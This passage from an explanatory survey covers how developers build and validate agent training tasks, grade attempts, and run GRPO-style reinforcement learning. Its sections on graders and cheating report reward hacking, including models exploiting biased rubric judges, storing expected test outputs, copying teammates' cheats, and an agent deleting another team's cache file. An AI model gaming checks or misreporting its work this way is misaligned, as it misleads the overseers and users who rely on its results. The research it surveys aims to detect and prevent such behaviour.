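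In the fourth stage, a different model attempts the task. Yu and colleagues used MiniMax-M2.5 for everyday work and Kimi K2.5 for computer use. Running the task exposes faults that are hard to spot by reading. For example, if the script checks for the status "closed" but the helpdesk offers only "open" and "resolved", every correct attempt will score zero.

Finally, an agent reads the attempt and its score and decides whether the task has a defect. It needs to read the attempt because a failure can come from a broken environment, an unclear instruction or the model's mistake. If the agent finds a defect, it fixes the environment or rewords the instruction, and the test runs again. The cycle repeats until the task passes every check.

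On average, an everyday task took 16.1 minutes and cost $4.36 to make, while a computer-use task took 21.3 minutes and cost $6.12. Yu and colleagues also made cheaper tasks for supervised fine-tuning by skipping the last two stages and having GPT-5.4 judge the attempts instead of writing a script. These cost $0.86 for an everyday task and $1.37 for a computer-use task. The reinforcement learning tasks cost more because scoring errors do more harm there. A wrong score in supervised fine-tuning lets one bad example into the data, but a faulty script in reinforcement learning scores many attempts, and training keeps pushing the model towards whatever the script accepts.

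The reinforcement learning runs used only 343 everyday tasks and 252 computer-use tasks. At the average prices, each set cost about $1,500 to generate. Even a set this small was useful. After supervised fine-tuning, the everyday model solved 21.7% of tasks on the ClawEval benchmark three times out of three, and reinforcement learning raised that share to 31.7%.

Separate evidence suggests that skipping the tests would harm training. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), only 48.6% of the tasks in web environments generated by a language model were feasible before repair. Three rounds of automatic repair raised this to 90.7%, and further rounds helped little. Models trained on the unrepaired environments learned poorly because many of their failures came from the environment.

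In *Agent World Model in the Wild*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) test each task more thoroughly. Their pipeline generates a fictional person with an occupation, contacts and ongoing projects, then fills a simulated computer with that person's websites, messages and files, one day at a time. Agents attempt each proposed task six times, three of them with hints. These agents are drawn from a pool of 18 combinations of models and agent programs, so one model's peculiarities are less likely to determine whether a task seems possible. A scoring script, a language model and an agent that inspects the computer must all agree about each attempt. After these and other checks, 341 tasks remained. GPT-6-Astra solved about 60% of them, so the open models that built the tasks made some that are difficult for a much stronger model.

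### Simulated tools and learning from failures

*Kimi K2* (2025), a report by the Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot, describes an earlier pipeline that creates tasks from descriptions of tools, without building working software. The team collected more than 3,000 real tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to software. They had a model write more than 20,000 others by dividing fields such as financial trading and robot control into narrower applications and inventing tools for each. They then created thousands of agents with different tools and instructions, and wrote tasks for each agent with a rubric listing what a successful attempt should do.

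For most of these tools, a simulator made up a plausible response to each of the agent's calls instead of running the tool. It also kept track of changes, so that a booking made in one step still existed in the next. Other models played users with different personalities. A judge compared each conversation with the rubric and kept only the successful ones. Simulation made it possible to cover thousands of tools, but the simulator might allow an action that real software would reject.

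Moonshot used these conversations for supervised fine-tuning, where the judge's decision only determined which examples to keep. For reinforcement learning on software, the team built tasks from public code changes and problem reports, with real code and tests that could run. Yu and colleagues, by contrast, built working environments for everyday tasks so that they could also use those tasks for reinforcement learning.

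Tasks can also be impossible when a model writes the instruction before anyone knows whether the environment permits a solution. *AutoGym* (2026) identifies this as a common weakness of earlier systems. It also warns that tasks written in one pass often seem hard only because convoluted wording hides a problem that a model of similar ability can solve. One remedy is to start from the possible actions. The pipeline in *K2-Horizon* (2026) maps which tools produce information that other tools need, then turns a path through this map into a task, so the task cannot require a tool that does not exist. For example, a path might start with a tool that finds a customer's number and continue with one that needs that number to list orders.

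*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, combines a similar map with a way to revise the tasks during training. The pipeline starts with skills published for agents. It removes unsafe, impossible and repeated ones, then adjusts the selection so that the most common subjects do not dominate. The remaining skills become links between states of the environment, and longer paths along these links give longer tasks. For example, a skill that turns a folder of receipts into a table can lead to one that turns a table into an expense report, but not to one that needs a video.

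For each path, the pipeline builds the environment first, then the task and then the grader. It checks each part before starting the next, so a fault in the environment is repaired before anything depends on it. Models then attempt the finished tasks, for reinforcement learning and to produce examples for later training. The developers count the failures by subject and by the construction stage that caused them. They use these counts to change how often the pipeline selects each skill and to revise the templates and prompts for the next set of tasks.

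Suppose half of the spreadsheet tasks fail because the files are damaged, while most calendar tasks fail because the model forgets to check for conflicts. The developer would need to fix the spreadsheet template and add more calendar practice. A developer who saw only the two failure rates might instead add more spreadsheet tasks with the same damaged files. The report on Intern-S2 does not isolate how much this loop contributes to the final model. The loop also can't reveal subjects missing from the original skills, because the pipeline produces no tasks on those subjects for the model to fail.

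The number of tasks in a dataset can be a poor measure of its variety. The same report lists 80,000 command-line tasks from NVIDIA that use just 8 environments, and 32,100 tasks from SWE-rebench-V2 that use 32,075 environments. Training on the NVIDIA set gives a model more instructions but far fewer different starting points.

### How starting material and wording affect the tasks

The starting material, or seed set, influences what a pipeline produces even when every finished task works. Let $\sigma(k)$ be the share of seeds of type $k$, and $v(k)$ the share of those seeds that become finished tasks. If training then draws every finished task equally often, type $k$ receives the share

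$$p(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)\,v(k)}{\sum_j \sigma(j)\,v(j)}.$$

Suppose half the seeds concern spreadsheets and half concern travel bookings, and 80% of the spreadsheet seeds but only 20% of the booking seeds survive. The finished set will be 80% spreadsheet tasks and 20% booking tasks.

Several filters have this kind of effect. The Intern-S2 pipeline discards skills that need unavailable logins or transactions with outside services. This makes sense for safety but removes some tasks people may want an agent to do. For their web-browsing agent, Yu and colleagues drew 900 tasks from existing collections and kept only those on popular websites, so the agent had no reinforcement learning tasks on obscure sites such as a small town's permit office.

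Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RMSWeb*, sampled anonymised user queries from a commercial search engine, without selecting them by hand or by difficulty, and had a language model turn them into tasks for a web agent. E-commerce made up 32.7% of the resulting tasks, travel and hospitality 21.0%, government services 15.1%, health 4.4%, education 3.7%, and local and home services 2.4%.

These shares may be accurate for the search engine's users, but people use a search engine to find shops and hotels, and usually not to get help rewriting a letter. In ChatGPT's log, writing and practical guidance are the two largest topics. A developer training a general assistant would get very different tasks from the two logs, even if the same people had produced both. Liu and colleagues later balanced the domains when they selected about 4,500 difficult moments for reinforcement learning. Balancing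 changes how much weight each subject gets, but it can't add subjects that people never brought to the search engine.

Training tasks can also be built from occupational data. A second pipeline in *K2-Horizon* takes its seeds from O\*NET, an American database of occupations and their tasks. This can cover jobs whose workers rarely use AI and so barely appear in usage logs. However, O\*NET lists what nurses or surveyors do, not which parts they would hand to a model, and it leaves out personal requests. The pipeline also keeps only online tools that an agent can reach, which again favours work that people already do through software. Its output went into an earlier stage of training rather than into reinforcement learning.

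The wording of a task can introduce its own bias. In Turing's Calendar Gym, a set of calendar tasks, success fell from about 90% to about 40% when the tasks left out exact identifiers. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the tasks were otherwise the same. The agent could see only part of other people's calendars and had to work out what it had permission to change and which steps came first. Without an exact identifier, it also had to work out which calendar was meant.

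Suppose that 80% of a developer's generated tasks contain exact identifiers, but only 10% of users' requests do. With the success rates above, the model would solve

$$0.8\times 90\% + 0.2\times 40\% = 80\%$$

of the developer's tasks but only

$$0.1\times 90\% + 0.9\times 40\% = 45\%$$

of the users' requests, although both sets ask for the same work.

Pipelines may push wording in this direction. Liu and colleagues had their model turn each search query into a task with an explicit website, goal and constraints. The final stage of Yu and colleagues' pipeline rewords ambiguous instructions. Some of this is necessary, because an instruction with two equally good readings can't be graded fairly. But "move my dentist appointment" is clear if the calendar contains only one dentist appointment, and a model should learn to check. An instruction should therefore count as ambiguous only if the environment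 doesn't contain enough information to settle its meaning.

Requests in training tasks are hard to word naturally, as an example from Wang and colleagues shows. A simulated employee mentions a colleague's approval in a chat and asks for help buying surge protectors, which sounds realistic. The message also gives the exact location of several files and lists the columns a new table must contain. These details help a script check the result, but someone asking a colleague for help would probably leave many of them out.

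### What tasks cost

Barber and Denain mostly heard prices between $200 and $2,000 per task, though a few especially complex software tasks cost about $20,000 each. They cite a figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis of about $20,000 for a simple replica of a website, while one interviewee put a high-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. If each replica supported 300 tasks, the simple one would add about $67 to the cost of each task and the complex one $1,000.

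Yu and colleagues' $4.36 is far below any of these prices, but the figures aren't directly comparable. Experts may supply knowledge that the generating model lacks, and a vendor's price includes supervision and profit. The $4.36 is the average cost of producing a task once the pipeline exists.

The purchase price is also only part of the expense. Barber and Denain cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, that developers spend about $2,400 on computing per task during reinforcement learning. If $b$ is the price of a task, $c$ the computing spent on it and $u$ the share of tasks that are usable, then each usable task costs

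$$\frac{b+c}{u}.$$

If each task needs $2,400 of computing, tasks bought for $200 each cost a total of $5,200 per usable task when half are usable. Tasks bought for $1,000 each cost about $3,800 per usable task when 90% are usable. The more expensive tasks are the better purchase here, even before counting the harm that training on faulty tasks can do.

The result depends on the size of the training run. Yu and colleagues trained their everyday model for 48 hours on eight graphics processors, or just over one processor-hour for each of the 343 tasks. Even with the cost of the machines that ran the attempts, this would be far less than $2,400 per task. A small project can therefore afford to test many cheap tasks and discard the bad ones, while a large laboratory has more reason to pay for quality before training starts.

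Vendors often sell the same tasks to several laboratories. Two founders told Barber and Denain that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. Contracts were often worth six or seven figures per quarter. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Some laboratories have since moved more of this work in-house, which avoids the vendor's margin and keeps their training priorities secret.

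Investors continued to fund vendors in 2026. Bespoke Labs, which builds environments for training and testing agents, raised $40 million in July (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). In October, Plato raised $16 million to build simulated workplaces (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Laboratories' spending on environments is harder to estimate. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, but this covers much more than environments.

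Spending more money does not always produce more good tasks. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees found it easier to recruit experts than to manage them and check their work. One researcher worried that contractors might secretly have a language model write their tasks, so the buyer would pay an expert's price for something a pipeline could produce for a few dollars. Checking a single environment for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the work, can take many rounds of revision. One founder said the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality limited the company's revenue.

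## Grading attempts, and the tasks that are hard to grade

A grader can reward an attempt that failed (a false positive) or withhold the reward from one that succeeded (a false negative). Which mistakes are likely depends on what the grader checks.

### Five kinds of grader

The simplest grader compares the model's answer with a stored one. It suits mathematics problems, factual look-ups and calculations such as a company's growth over five years. Because it checks only the answer, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer reached by sound reasoning. A random guess on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time. A crude comparison may also reject "0.5" because the stored answer is "1/2".

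Software tests suit requests to write or repair code. If they leave out a case, a program that gets that case wrong can still pass. Tests that are too specific can reject correct programs. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tests that check for an exact error message or function name. For *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI audited the 27.6% of that benchmark's problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that some tests also pass or fail by chance, which adds noise to the reward.

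For bookings, record updates and other office work, a program can inspect the system after the attempt, for example to see whether a refund appears in the order database. Such a check covers only the conditions its author thought of. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams of programmers share. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and a check on free space alone would have rewarded it. Each new goal also needs its own check. To create variations on their computer-use tasks in *RLAnything*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had to prepare new checking files, which they did for 47 of 230 training tasks.

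Many requests have no single right answer and leave nothing in a database to inspect. For a medical question, a report or a reply to a customer, a developer can write a rubric and give each criterion a weight. A language model acting as judge decides whether the attempt meets each one. If $g_k$ is 1 when the judge accepts criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

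$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

This fails when the judge credits something the answer doesn't contain, or when the list omits something that matters.

Finally, a developer can train a model to predict which of two outputs people would prefer, as Ouyang and colleagues did for GPT-3. Learned preference scores suit tone, style and other matters of taste, because people can often choose between two drafts without being able to state a rule. But the predictor tends to score answers higher for superficial features such as length or certain formatting, as Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Training for too long against such a score can also make answers worse. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which, past a certain point, further training lowered the scores from a more reliable scoring model.

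### Why harder tasks need stricter graders

Suppose a model makes 2,000 attempts at tasks that it solves 10% of the time, and the grader rewards every correct attempt and 5% of the failures. The grader rewards 200 correct attempts and 90 failures, so 31% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. If the model instead makes 2,000 attempts at harder tasks that it solves only 1% of the time, the same grader rewards 20 correct attempts and 99 failures, so 83% of the rewarded attempts are wrong.

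In general, let $a$ be the share of attempts that truly succeed, $h$ the share of those successes that the grader passes, and $f$ the share of failures that it passes. The share of rewarded attempts that are wrong is

$$\frac{f(1-a)}{ha+f(1-a)}.$$

The developer would have to cut $f$ from 5% to about 0.45% to bring the harder tasks back to 31%. Harder tasks therefore need stricter graders that reject more failures without also rejecting more correct solutions. A grader that halves $f$ but also rejects half of the correct solutions leaves the share at 83%.

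The effect of these errors also depends on whether they are random. If a faulty test passes failures at random, it rewards no particular mistake more than the others. Real successes still score higher on average, so training still improves the model, but more slowly. If the 99 failures all exploit the same loophole, training makes that exploit more common, and $f$ rises in the next round.

### Checking a task before training on it

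A developer can start checking a test by confirming that it accepts a reference solution, one already known to be correct. Prime Intellect did this for its software tasks and also confirmed that the unchanged code failed. But a test that accepts the reference solution may still reject a different correct solution or accept a wrong one.

A second person can then attempt the task using only the instruction. This "blind solve" can reveal information that the task's author assumed but didn't state. One founder told Barber and Denain that a task the model never solves may be impossible, unless another person has solved it blind.

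A less expensive way to screen tasks is to have a model attempt each one repeatedly. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. This rule discards some good tasks. A model with a 2% success rate will fail all 64 attempts with probability $0.98^{64}\approx 27\%$, and all 128 with probability 8%. The rule also lets in bad tasks. If a grader passes 5% of failures at random, there is a 96% chance that it will pass at least one of 64 attempts at an impossible task.

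Someone has to read the attempts that passed, starting with the suspiciously good ones, such as when a weak model solves a task that stronger models fail or finishes in far fewer steps than the reference solution. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a model may search for a published solution, or find the fix in later versions of the code if the developer has left them in the project's history.

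For FrontierCode, Lu and colleagues had maintainers of well-known open-source projects spend more than 40 hours on each task. The team also tried to fool the graders, and a researcher reviewed every task by hand. They report a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. The 150 tasks took more than 6,000 hours in total, so a developer with tens of thousands of training tasks has to automate most of this work.

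Cognition has automated part of it for its own models. In *SWE-1.7* (2026), Pan, Baronio and colleagues describe a pipeline that runs each task through automatic tests, removes tasks the model would learn little from, and hardens the rest against reward hacking. According to *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), Cognition used earlier checkpoints of its next model, SWE-2 (versions saved during development), in a loop that repeatedly hardened the graders before the model's release in September. In such a loop, a checkpoint might pass a test by storing the expected outputs instead of calculating them. The developer would then add a test with new inputs, and the next checkpoint would try again.

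Such a loop can find the loopholes that this model tends to use, including some that a human reviewer wouldn't think of. A more capable checkpoint may find others, so one round is not enough. SWE-2 gained 5 to 6 points over its starting model on many benchmarks, but Cognition also tripled the number of environments and changed the training algorithm, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the stricter graders.

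### How ease of grading shapes the choice of tasks

Training mixes lean towards easily checked work, such as mathematics and code, partly because developers choose it. One founder told Barber and Denain that laboratories look for work that is valuable and easy to quantify. But a developer can also end up with few advice tasks unintentionally, because nobody managed to write a grader that passed validation.

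Advice is hard to grade because its results may take years to appear and depend on the person's circumstances. The surest way to judge a plan is to carry it out, and several different plans may work equally well. In a negotiation, the final price is easy to measure, but a grader that measures only the price will also reward lying. Good judges may disagree about a wedding speech because their tastes differ. People often want help with tasks like these. Making decisions is the most common work activity among American ChatGPT users.

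Ease of grading also affects what a model learns within coding. A researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions may pass the tests and earn the same reward, although some are better designed. Lu and colleagues cite experiments by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which high-scoring models often wrote fixes that a project's maintainers would not have accepted. FrontierCode therefore combines tests with the maintainers' written criteria. A solution scores zero if it fails a criterion that would make a maintainer refuse the code.

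Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised these standards and made the tasks larger. SWE-2's score fell from 50.0% on the previous version to 23.9%, while Claude Opus 5.5's fell only from 54.6% to 45.5%. The larger tasks may explain part of the drop, but SWE-2's gap to Opus 5.5 still grew from 4.6 points to 21.6.

### Gains from training on written criteria

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI tested whether written criteria could extend training to questions without a single right answer. For each of about 20,000 medical prompts, a language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, including pitfalls to avoid. The small model Qwen2.5-7B then wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini graded them. In the most successful version, GPT-4o-mini read the criteria and gave each answer one overall mark. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by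 physicians, the model trained this way scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than one trained on marks given without criteria.

They also ran a smaller experiment with 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives an overall mark | 23.9% |
| Judge compares the attempt with a reference answer | 31.7% |
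| Criteria written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria written by people | 34.8% |
| Criteria written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Models can write criteria far more cheaply than physicians can, so the last two rows suggest that a developer could use model-written criteria to cover many subjects. However, the model still needed good reference answers, and a fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

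GPT-4o-mini graded both the training attempts and the HealthBench answers, which weakens the main comparison. A model that had learned to get high scores from GPT-4o-mini without giving better answers would also have done well on HealthBench. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, was smaller, at up to 7%, but it is better evidence of real improvement because the scores did not depend on a judge model.

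Written criteria can also work for tasks with many steps. For *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (2026), Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues built a simulated seller of computer parts and trained the model GLM 4.6 on 1,000 customer-service tasks. Experts wrote specific criteria for each task, such as whether the reply mentions that a power supply is too weak for the customer's graphics card. The reward was the share of criteria met. After training, the model met every criterion on 36.76% of 150 tasks kept out of training, up from 25.37%. Such specific criteria leave a judge little room for opinion. But the judge assessed the final reply, so a false claim to have issued a refund might pass unless the order was also checked.

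The best argument for this kind of grading is that without it, models could not be trained by reinforcement learning on much everyday work. Training with an imperfect judge may still lead a model to mention a dangerous drug interaction that it used to leave out.

### Learning to please the judge

Written criteria can also reward whatever the judge accepts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, including Gunjal, compared training under a weak judge and a strong one. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, the model that Gunjal and colleagues had used. It wrongly credited a criterion in 10.3% of its medical judgements and 19.8% of its science judgements, measured against a panel of three stronger models. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in 4.8% and 5.5%, respectively.

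Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the model had just begun to satisfy according to its judge. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. The grader's error rate, $f$ in the earlier example, can therefore grow as the model learns which mistakes earn a reward.

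Both judges made the same types of mistake. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited an answer with a claim it didn't contain, or accepted an answer that was on the right topic but missed the specific point. A developer can reduce the first type by splitting a criterion such as "names the drug and its dose" into two.

A better judge cannot make up for an incomplete list of criteria. When the three models on the panel compared answers using the criteria, they preferred the medical model trained under the strong judge to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts. Without the criteria, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 points less accurate, 1.10 less relevant and 2.91 less concise.

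The likely reason is that 90.2% of the criteria's weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% for being correct or leaving something out. Someone writing criteria can list the facts an answer should include much more easily than all the ways it could mislead. An answer that adds nine relevant facts and one false one can therefore gain reward. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational. The judges that weren't given criteria were also language models, and patients may not share their preference for short answers. But these judges agreed that accuracy had fallen, which is harder to dismiss as a matter of taste.

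*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives direct evidence that biased judges can cause reward hacking. Wang, Hao and colleagues deliberately biased the judges by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen irrelevant feature: certain words, a certain format, a blessing, or praise for itself. In six of eight combinations of feature and dataset, the model learned to collect the bonus while its score without the bonus stalled or fell. The small model they trained scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after ordinary training, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

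The model discovered a bias sooner when the feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones, because training then encouraged the feature and good answers together. The bonus was large, and a real judge's biases may be weaker, but a real judge may have several, and nobody knows in advance what they are. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem, in which a small model trained on expert criteria improved most in style, phrasing and format but still failed to meet some criteria about facts and content.

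Developers can respond at several points. *RubricArmor* repairs faulty criteria before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model cannot adapt to one fixed list. It also recommends tracking the gap between the training judge's scores and those of a stronger judge from another model family. A widening gap suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge, while a constant gap may only mean that one judge is more generous.

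Developers who can't afford a stronger judge can use a warning sign from Mahmoud and colleagues that needs no judge. They show the model the criteria, let it write answers, and then measure how much less probable those answers would be if it had not seen the criteria. This difference shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria without a reminder. In all four of their main runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. Under the weak judges, the training reward kept rising long after that peak, so a developer who watched only the reward would have stopped too late.

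### How often finished models cheat

Reward hacking can happen whether the reward comes from a language model judge, software tests, checks on a system's state, or live users. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently said resistance to it was the most important quality of a training task, although models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

Counting how often agents use loopholes is difficult because people and model judges can both miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants known loopholes in command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The count is reliable for the planted loopholes, but an agent may also find others.

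In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* published cheating rates for 20 models. The security company ran each model repeatedly through 25 scenarios involving ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. According to Faisal, the seven lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic models, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. Capable models can evidently have very low cheating rates on these scenarios. It is unclear from these figures whether the differences come from better graders, later training against cheating or something else.

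How often models cheat also depends on what they know about how their work will be judged. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), Vaid ran 17 experiments with six leading models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing another agent cheat. Of the agents that then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

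## Turning attempts into training updates

The simplest way to turn scored attempts into training updates is to keep the successful ones and train the model on them as if an expert had written them.

### Training on successes alone

The model attempts each task several times. The developer discards the failures, a step called rejection sampling, and uses supervised fine-tuning to make the remaining attempts more probable. The improved model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

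*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced an early version of this idea, called expert iteration, for the board game Hex. A slow search looked ahead for good moves, a neural network learned to imitate them, and the network then guided the next search. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied a similar cycle to reasoning in words. The small model GPT-J wrote out its reasoning for each question, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. It reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, almost matching the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned model 30 times its size.

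GPT-J learned nothing from questions it never answered correctly, so it eventually stopped improving. Zelikman and colleagues therefore gave it the correct answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and trained it on the reasoning with the hint removed. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) tried such hints with Google's PaLM 2 models but found that the hints led to many solutions with correct answers and faulty reasoning. Their method, ReST-EM, used no hints. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems, and the researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data.

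Training on these solutions worked better than training on human-written ones, even with only one solution per problem. Three rounds brought the larger model to 41.9% on the test problems, compared with 40.3% for a single round with three times as many solutions. This small difference suggests that new attempts by an improved model help more than extra attempts by the old one. On programming problems, however, a second round lowered test scores, probably because the model had overfitted to the 2,342 training problems.

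Developers still use this method, often between stages of reinforcement learning. Near the end of R1's first reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek-AI built a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples by filtering the model's attempts. Roughly three quarters of the examples were reasoning problems. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Alibaba followed the same recipe for its larger Qwen 3 models, as did Xiaomi for MiMo.

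### Learning from failures too

Reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward, which for one task $x$ is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r(x,y),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $y$ runs over every possible attempt. The gradient, written $\nabla_\theta$, is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises this average fastest. The rewards do not depend on the weights, so

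$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

Nobody can add up all possible attempts, but a rule of calculus, $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, turns the sum into an average over the attempts the model makes:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big].$$

A few attempts are therefore enough to estimate the policy gradient. For each attempt, training computes the change to the weights that would make that attempt more likely, then applies the change in proportion to the reward.

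An attempt consists of many tokens, and the logarithm turns the product of their probabilities into a sum:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is the $t$-th token the model wrote and $h_t$ is everything before it. The formula has no terms for tool responses because their probabilities, given what the model did, do not depend on the model's weights.

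If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, every failure is multiplied by zero, and only the successes remain. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that their filtering was an approximation of this rule. To use the failures as well, the training program subtracts a baseline, $b$, from every reward. A fixed baseline leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all attempts always add up to 1:

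$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[\,b\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,]=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

The difference $r-b$ is the advantage. With a baseline between 0 and 1, successes have a positive advantage and failures a negative one, so training makes the text of successes more likely and the text of failures less likely. The baseline helps because a real update uses only a few hundred attempts. Suppose a model usually scores 0.95 on a task and one attempt scores 0.90. Without a baseline, training pushes the model strongly towards this below-average attempt, and better attempts have to outweigh that push. With a baseline of 0.95, training pushes the model slightly away from it.

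### Comparing attempts at the same task

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a second model that predicts the reward, which roughly doubles the memory needed for training. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek-R1 made popular in 2025, instead has the model attempt the same task several times and uses the average reward as the baseline.

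Suppose two of eight attempts succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of $1-0.25=+0.75$ and each failure $0-0.25=-0.25$. The positive and negative advantages add up to the same amount, 1.5. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, a measure of their spread. When a share $p$ of the attempts succeed, the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)}=\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433,$$

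so the advantages become about +1.73 and −0.58. The table gives the results for other groups of eight.

| Successes | Success, before division | Failure, before division | Success, after division | Failure, after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.875 | −0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.125 | −0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

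The division nearly triples the advantages when just one attempt succeeds, but only doubles them when four do. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that this gives too much emphasis to groups in which almost all attempts succeed or almost all fail. Evenly split groups still have the largest total advantage (ignoring signs), but it is 1.5 times that of groups with one success, down from 2.3 times without the division.

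With large groups, the division also changes the training goal from maximising the average pass rate $p$ to maximising the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. An improvement of one percentage point then counts about 2.3 times as much on a task with a 5% pass rate as on one with a 50% pass rate. A developer who has matched the training mix to user demand would therefore be reweighting the tasks without meaning to.

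The Cursor team leaves out the division by the standard deviation for another reason. Composer 2's reward covers coding style and length as well as correctness, so equally correct attempts can score slightly differently. Suppose all eight attempts are correct, but four score 1.00 and four score 0.98 because they took longer. The advantages are +0.01 and −0.01, and the standard deviation is 0.01. Division turns the advantages into +1 and −1, the same as if four attempts had succeeded and four had failed. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes this as small differences in behaviour getting "massively upweighted".

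Composer 2 also drops GRPO's division by the length of the attempt. With that division, a failed attempt of 10,000 tokens gets the same total penalty as one of 1,000 tokens, so each of its tokens gets only a tenth as much. Long failures are then discouraged less per token, a bias identified by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Leaving aside a penalty for drifting too far and corrections for older attempts, Composer 2's update for a group of $G$ attempts amounts to

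$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\sum_{i=1}^{G}(r_i-\bar r)\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid h_{i,t}),$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $\bar r$ is the group's average.

Developers use different baselines. Cognition gives longer attempts more weight in the average, and reports that this made SWE-2's training much more stable.

### Why old attempts become misleading

A model's own attempts show the mistakes it makes. Expert solutions rarely include editing the wrong file, so they seldom show how to notice this error and recover. If the model often edits the wrong file, its own attempts will include many examples, some ending in recovery and others in failure.

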